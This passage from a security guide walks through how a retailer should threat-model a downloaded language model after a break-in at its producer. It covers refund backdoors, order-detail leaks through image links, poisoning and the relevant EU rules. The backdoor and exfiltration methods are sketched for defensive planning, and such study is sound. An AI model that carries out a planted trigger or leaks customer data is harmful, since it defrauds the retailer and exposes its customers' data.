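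| Capability assumed | An attacker could read and influence the parameters, but not write to them |
| Grounds | The fingerprint matched the one on the producer's page on 10 March, and the producer is well known |
| Threats affected | Excludes all attacks that involve editing the model file |
| Impact if wrong | Undeserved refunds, leaked order details |
| Whom to ask | The producer's security contact |
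| Owner | The engineer who follows up, by name |
| Review date | 10 September |
| Events that force a review | New version, change of producer, incident, new attack, failed signature scheme |

The version number alone does not identify the file, because someone with access to the producer's account could upload a different file under the same number. The download date matters because reports of a break-in usually include dates. A team that downloaded the model a month before the break-in may be unaffected, but it can only know this if it recorded the date.

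The grounds should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "the fingerprint matched the one on this page on this date". If a ground depends on a digital signature, the entry should include the signature scheme.

The review date helps catch changes that nobody announces. How often to review depends on how quickly the grounds for the assumption could stop being true. A yearly check may be enough for a file in the retailer's own storage, while a hosted model that its provider can replace overnight might need a monthly one.

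### Sharing an assumption between products

Suppose the retailer also uses the same model file in an internal tool that summarises suppliers' contracts. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that the two products can share their security assumptions about the model, because these depend on how the producer made it, not on how the retailer uses it. The consequences of a backdoor still differ between the products. An attacker might use it to get refunds from the support assistant, while a supplier might put the trigger in a contract so that the summary leaves out a price increase. Checking refunds against order records would protect the assistant but not the contract tool.

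It therefore makes sense to record the asset, capability, grounds and review events in one shared entry, and to list threats and impacts separately for each product. When the shared entry changes, the owners of both products can see that they have work to do.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add the condition that the justifications must be up to date. They argue that confirming earlier justifications is still easier than repeating the whole analysis. This is clearly true of a fingerprint, which takes minutes to check, but less clear for a producer's reputation, which has no standard check. Teams may also skip the check. Security Compass' *Evolving threat modeling for agility and business value* lists a common bad practice of cutting and pasting from an earlier threat model instead of thinking about its assumptions.

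The argument for reuse also needs two qualifications. First, both products must use the same file, since a compressed copy or a hosted version is handled by other parties and needs its own entry. Second, teams can share the same facts about the producer, but how much evidence they should require depends on the product. A well-known name might be enough for a tool that drafts product descriptions, but not for one that can issue refunds.

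### A break-in at the producer

Suppose that on 2 June the producer announces that an intruder controlled its account on the model repository from 3 to 24 March. The intruder could have replaced the model file and the published fingerprint together. The retailer downloaded the model on 10 March, so the matching fingerprint is no longer a reason to rule out tampering.

The producer's reputation doesn't justify the old assumption either, because it was a reason to think such a break-in was unlikely, and one has now happened. The retailer withdraws the assumption and goes back to the default assumption that an attacker could have changed the file in any way. It keeps the old entry with an end date, so anyone can later see which decisions depended on it.

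Full control of the file includes the weaker capabilities. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues deliberately made this rule cautious, so an analyst has to decide that a capability is out of reach rather than prove that it is within reach.

The team then compares its footprint with the known attacks again, but it needs to recheck only the attacks it had excluded. Adding a capability can bring attacks into scope but can't remove any, because if the new footprint F′ contains the old footprint F, then F′ meets every set of requirements that F met. The team can search its saved explanations for those that depended on the model file.

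The following table shows five attacks on the assistant.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund backdoor planted through web text | Contribute to the base model's training data; make limited changes to inputs | In scope | In scope |
| Refund backdoor edited into the model file | Make limited changes to the parameters and to inputs | Out of scope | In scope |
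| Order details leaked through image links | Make limited changes to the parameters; a chat window that loads images from any address | Out of scope | In scope |
| Bad answers for every customer | Make limited changes to the parameters | Out of scope | In scope |
| Hostile code in the model file | Replace the file; a loader that runs code | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The attacker leaks order details by editing the model so that its replies include a tiny image whose web address contains the customer's order. When the customer's browser fetches the image, the attacker's server receives the details. The chat window loads images from any address, which is an in-scope vulnerability that the team might earlier have considered minor. The vulnerability hasn't changed, but what happened at the producer has made it much more important.

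Hostile code stays out of scope because the retailer's loader accepts only a format that holds numbers. If the loader also accepted formats that can hold code, the same break-in would put hostile code in scope. Bad answers for every customer are in scope, but the retailer would probably have noticed them in its tests before launch.

### Replacing the model or adding a control

The easiest first step is to find out whether the file was changed. The producer may have a backup that the intruder could not reach, or another company may have downloaded the same version before 3 March. If the fingerprint of such a copy matches the retailer's, the intruder did not alter the retailer's file, and the team can restore the old assumption with better evidence than before. If it doesn't match, the retailer's file differs from the one the producer released, and the retailer should stop using it.

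The decision is harder if nobody can supply a clean copy for several weeks. In the meantime, the retailer could check every refund against the order record and stop the chat window from loading outside images. Engineers could probably make both changes within days. The refund check would also protect against a backdoor planted through web text, which a fresh copy of the same model would still contain.

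However, these controls cover only the attacks on the list, and someone who could rewrite the model might have thought of others. If the retailer keeps the model, it must also keep "write" in the footprint and design every future feature for a model that may be compromised. For example, it could not safely let the assistant change delivery addresses without another independent check.

The retailer should probably switch off refunds immediately, add both controls, and replace the base model at the next monthly retraining. Replacing the model takes relatively little extra work because the retailer retrains every month anyway. A company that had spent half a year adapting its model might reasonably keep it behind strict controls for longer.

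The replacement could also inherit a problem through the retailer's own data. The retailer trains each new version on recent conversations, and the suspect model wrote half of every conversation. Those conversations could pass on a trait through subliminal learning even if nothing in them looks wrong. If the retailer switches to a clean copy of the same base model, it should leave out conversations with the suspect model, or at least justify including them.

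### Events that force a review

A break-in is one of several events that should lead a team to review an assumption before its scheduled date.

| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New model version | All grounds that depend on tests or a fingerprint of the old file |
| Change of producer, such as a sale or an account transfer | Reputation, and who can now upload files |
| Incident at the producer or one of its suppliers | Dates, and what the intruder could read or change |
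| New attack | The attack's requirements against each product's footprint, and any ground that the research contradicts |
| Failed cryptographic scheme | Every ground that depends on a signature or fingerprint |

Sometimes a new attack adds an entry to the collection of known attacks, and the team compares that entry with its existing footprints without changing any assumption. Research can also undermine the grounds for an assumption, as the experiments by Souly and colleagues did for any assumption that relied on the size of a producer's dataset.

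Someone also has to watch for each event. The owner could subscribe to the producer's security notices and the repository's record of changes. For a hosted model, the owner might have to rely on the monthly comparison with saved answers.

Changes to the retailer's own product can affect the consequences of an attack at the producer, but not what the attacker could have done there. If the retailer connects the assistant to its payment system, the team should repeat the comparison even if all the grounds for the assumption still hold.

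### A scheme fails, but nobody says which one

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are an unusual reason to review an assumption. The two companies named no algorithms, so the retailer cannot look up whether the weaknesses affect the signature scheme its model's producer uses.

The retailer can still treat a signature that uses one of NIST's unaffected post-quantum standards as good grounds for an assumption. It can mark entries that depend on older schemes as under review and ask the producers when they plan to switch. Withdrawing all of these assumptions at once would be excessive, because the companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The companies' own deadline for switching, the first half of 2027, is a reasonable latest date for the retailer's next review.

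The team can do this sorting only if it recorded which scheme each ground depends on. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December has six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a signature the retailer checked two years ago was no stronger then than it is now. Someone else might have found the same weakness earlier and used it to forge signatures, so a review should cover past downloads as well as future ones.

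The fingerprint that the retailer took when it downloaded the model is probably still reliable. Hash functions produce such fingerprints, and one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is also built from them. If that standard is unaffected, the common hash functions probably are too.

### ETSI's standard for AI security

European rules now require some of this work. The most specific are in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

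An organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the decision in writing. It must also assess the risk, have controls to reduce it, and share the documentation with users. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier offered the component. This explains why the organisation used the model but gives no reason to believe that an attacker hadn't changed it. The retailer could meet the requirement and still have no grounds for a narrower assumption, so the required controls are more valuable than the written justification.

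Organisations must also carry out due diligence on outside providers and rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. ETSI's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, so this would apply to the retailer as well as the producer. The standard recommends regular reviews of the threat model but does not set an interval.

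Some of the duties on producers would give customers better grounds for their assumptions. Producers must publish fingerprints of the model components they release and document where their public training data came from. They should record at least the source of each item, such as a page's address, and when they obtained it. If someone later reports that a web page was poisoned, a producer with these records can check whether it trained on that page during the affected period. Producers must also tell the organisations running their models about AI security threats that the producers cannot resolve, so that those organisations can include the threats in their threat models.

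### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It would be most relevant to the retailer if the retailer sold its assistant to other shops as software. Article 13, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when integrating third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. Manufacturers must also include in their technical documentation a cybersecurity risk assessment and a clear justification for treating any security requirement as inapplicable.

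Most of the EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations take effect on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission published guidance on them on 27 July 2026. According to the consultancy Thomas Murray's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the guidance clarifies when cloud processing is part of a product and when it is an outside dependency that requires due diligence. For a product that uses a hosted model, this distinction is close to the question of where product scope ends.

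The Act's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, also affects the choice of a replacement model. It treats an update as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, or if it changes the type of hazard or increases the risk. The manufacturer must then verify that the product still complies and may need a new formal assessment. A security update that only reduces risk does not normally count.

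Replacing a suspect model with a clean copy would therefore probably not be a substantial modification. But it could be one if the retailer switched to a model that also accepts photographs and let customers upload pictures of damaged furniture, because the preamble lists adding a new input element as an example of a change that can count. ETSI has a related requirement that developers manage the risk from functions a product doesn't need, such as image processing in a model used only for text.

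ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the reporting deadlines that have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

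Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's guide, says that a manufacturer must report active exploitation of a vulnerability in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise reporting is voluntary, but the manufacturer must still deal with the vulnerability and tell whoever maintains the component.

These deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so it would have nothing to report while a backdoor went unnoticed.

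### Information under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the lack of information more directly. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare and update documentation for companies that build AI systems on those models. Where applicable, the documentation must include the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

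This documentation could help the retailer justify a narrower assumption about poisoned text. But the Act does not require it for models with a free and open-source licence and publicly available parameters, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The retailer downloaded its model from a public repository, so the model's producer may well be exempt. The producer would still have to publish a summary of the training content, but this might list large sources without explaining how the producer filtered them.

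The list of information that providers must give these companies also doesn't include break-ins, so the retailer still needs its own way to find out if someone has taken over the producer's account.

### Exploitability statements

A team that learns of a flaw in a component still has to work out whether the flaw affects its product. A scanner that compares a bill of materials with a public list of vulnerabilities flags every product that contains the affected component, including those that never use the faulty part. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange* (VEX), which grew out of US government work on software inventories, lets a supplier state whether its product is affected in a form that software can read.

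A VEX statement identifies a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses:

- **Not affected:** the vulnerability does not require any action in this product.
- **Affected:** customers should act, and the supplier recommends how.
- **Fixed:** this version contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier does not yet know.

A supplier that chooses "not affected" must explain why. The standard reasons include that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code, that the product never runs it, and that an attacker cannot control it.

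Suppose the retailer sells its assistant to other shops, and researchers find a flaw in the image-processing part of a library that the assistant uses. If the assistant accepts only text and never runs that part, the retailer can issue a "not affected" statement, and the shops can work on something else. If the retailer later lets customers upload photographs, the statement may become false, even though neither the library nor the flaw has changed. The retailer should therefore record the text-only design as the reason for the statement and review the statement when the design changes.

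A VEX statement is a guarantee from the supplier to the shop that receives it. The shop can use it to exclude a threat, but the guarantee depends on the supplier's honesty and on how the shop uses the product. For example, the supplier's reason may be that attackers cannot control the vulnerable code, but a shop that connects the assistant to a public form may give them that control.

VEX suits faults in AI software libraries better than faults in models. Each VEX statement refers to an identified vulnerability, and suppliers can usually determine whether their product runs a particular piece of code. A possible backdoor is harder to assess because its trigger may be unknown, so a supplier would have little basis for choosing "not affected". After the break-in, the producer could still use VEX to list the file versions that the intruder might have replaced. The appropriate status would be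 "under investigation" until the producer had compared those files with clean copies.
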